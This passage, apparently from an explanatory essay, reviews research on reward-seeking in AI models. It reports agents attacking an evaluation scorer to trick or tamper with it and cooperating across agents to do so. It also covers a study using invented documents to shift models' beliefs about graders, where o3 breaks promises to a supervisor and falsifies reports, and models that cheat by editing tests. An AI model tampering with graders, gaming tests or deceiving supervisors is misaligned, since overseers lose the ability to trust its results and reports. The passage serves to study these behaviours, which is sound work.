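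*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) summarises the findings for Redwood Research, which took part in the investigation. In their written reasoning, agents most often said they joined the attack to learn how the scorer worked so that they could trick it or tamper with it. They rarely seemed motivated to deceive people. The investigators relied heavily on AI systems, which they describe as often unreliable, to read more than a thousand very long transcripts.

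Some agents risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the others, which fits badly with the idea that each agent wanted only its own success. They may have been pursuing a shared aim of beating the scorer, or following a learned tendency to cooperate. The Decoder reports that METR has asked AI companies to investigate what "motives" lie behind such incidents and how training and deployment produce them.

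### Changing beliefs about the grader

Like the three heating robots, models with different motives can behave identically in training. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), from OpenAI and the safety organisation Apollo Research, change what a model believes its grader rewards to distinguish models that aim for a high score from models that aim to do the task. They define reward-seeking as the degree to which a model represents its grader and acts on beliefs about what the grader rewards.

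In one experiment, researchers train two copies of a model, each on thousands of invented documents such as news articles and company memos. One copy's documents describe a grader that prefers one style of code and users who prefer another. The other copy's documents reverse these preferences. If each copy then writes code in the style its grader supposedly prefers, the difference in style comes from the copies' beliefs about the grader.

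The documents must also include the users' preferences. In early trials with only one set of preferences, models assumed that everyone else shared them, so a model trying to please users might also have adopted the grader's style. When the preferences were in the prompt instead of the documents, some models recognised the conflict as a test and chose the users' style because they expected evaluators to approve.

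To check the method, Højmark and colleagues trained one version of gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model with public weights, to please the grader, another to please users and a third to please OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, the method identified the right target for each version. On three other sets of tasks, the version trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader, as the original model had. They attribute this to weak training of that version.

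They then tested four stages of a reinforcement learning run for OpenAI's o3 model that aimed at capabilities, with no safety training. Across 14 sets of coding tasks, the model's tendency to side with the grader grew during the run. Its choices between users, leadership and European law, included as a control, changed comparatively little.

The method also worked on honesty. In one task, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, but could finish the task only by using it.

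| Stage of training | Promises broken if the grader rewards finishing | Promises broken if the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The invented leadership held the opposite view to the grader in each case. Believing that the grader rewarded finishing roughly doubled the early model's odds of breaking its promise and multiplied the late model's odds by about 68. The late model broke its promise about as often before reading any documents as it did after reading that the grader rewarded finishing, so the experiment mainly shows that a belief about the grader could make it honest. Results were similar in a second task, in which the model could falsify a report.

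Redwood Research supplied two models that had learned to cheat on programming tests by editing the tests. The documents never mentioned this trick, but both models were more sensitive than their originals to the grader's supposed taste in code. The average difference between copies rose from 33 to 86 percentage points in gpt-oss-120b, and from 2 to 15 in Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5. By learning to cheat, gpt-oss-120b had apparently learned something more general than a single trick, though the evidence for Kimi K2.5 is much weaker.

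Højmark and colleagues also discuss a November 2025 Anthropic study of reward hacking in production training. In it, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues found that rewarding a model for unintended behaviour can make it misbehave in other ways too. A partial remedy is to change the training instructions so that the rewarded behaviour no longer goes against them. If that helps, what a model learns from a reward depends partly on the instructions in its input when it earned the reward.

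The document method also has limits. The o3 results come from one training run, and most of the tasks were short. A model that shows no effect may not be reward-seeking, or it may have failed to recall the documents while working. The extra training might also change more than the intended beliefs, although the same documents had much less effect on the early o3 model than on the late one.

### Reward, passing results and habits

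A model that exploits a test might be pursuing reward, meaning the number that changes its weights. It might be pursuing a passing result, whether or not anyone uses that result for training. Or it might be repeating habits that once earned reward, with no further aim. The three explanations predict different behaviour in cases that ordinary training seldom includes:

| Situation | Pursuit of reward | Pursuit of a passing result | Narrow habit |
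|---|---|---|---|
| The model learns that the grader's preferences have changed | adapts | adapts | carries on as before |
| The visible test no longer affects training, but a hidden score does | follows the hidden score | follows the visible test | carries on as before |
| The model can raise the training score without passing the test | raises it | has no reason to | has no reason to |

The experiments with invented documents are cases of the first situation, and they are evidence against narrow habits in the late o3 model and in the cheating version of gpt-oss-120b. They don't rule out a broad habit of working out what a grader will score highly and producing it, which might be hard to tell apart from a goal. A narrow habit is enough to explain the self-grading models. The agents that attacked Hugging Face adapted to what they believed about the scorer during an evaluation, where a score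 normally measures a model without training it. This fits the pursuit of a passing result slightly better than the pursuit of reward, but an agent might not be able to tell evaluation from training, or might act the same way in both.

None of these studies tests the second situation. Højmark and colleagues use "grader" for a reward model in training, a scorer in an evaluation and a monitor in ordinary use, so their results can't show whether a model seeks reward or a passing result. Their method could be adapted to test this. One set of documents would describe a visible test that gives loops a higher score and only reports results to users. Another would describe a hidden score that is higher for a different style and alone determines how the weights change. A second copy of the model would be trained on documents with the two styles swapped. In both copies, a reward-seeker would write in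 the style that raises the hidden score, and a model trying to pass would write in the style that does better on the visible test.

A model that follows the hidden score might want reward for its own sake, or it might want to avoid changes to its weights that would interfere with some other goal. To distinguish these motives, researchers could add to the documents that the current task is the last one the model will be scored on, and that its weights will not change afterwards. A model that wanted reward for its own sake would still follow the hidden score, while one that was only protecting another goal would have no reason to.
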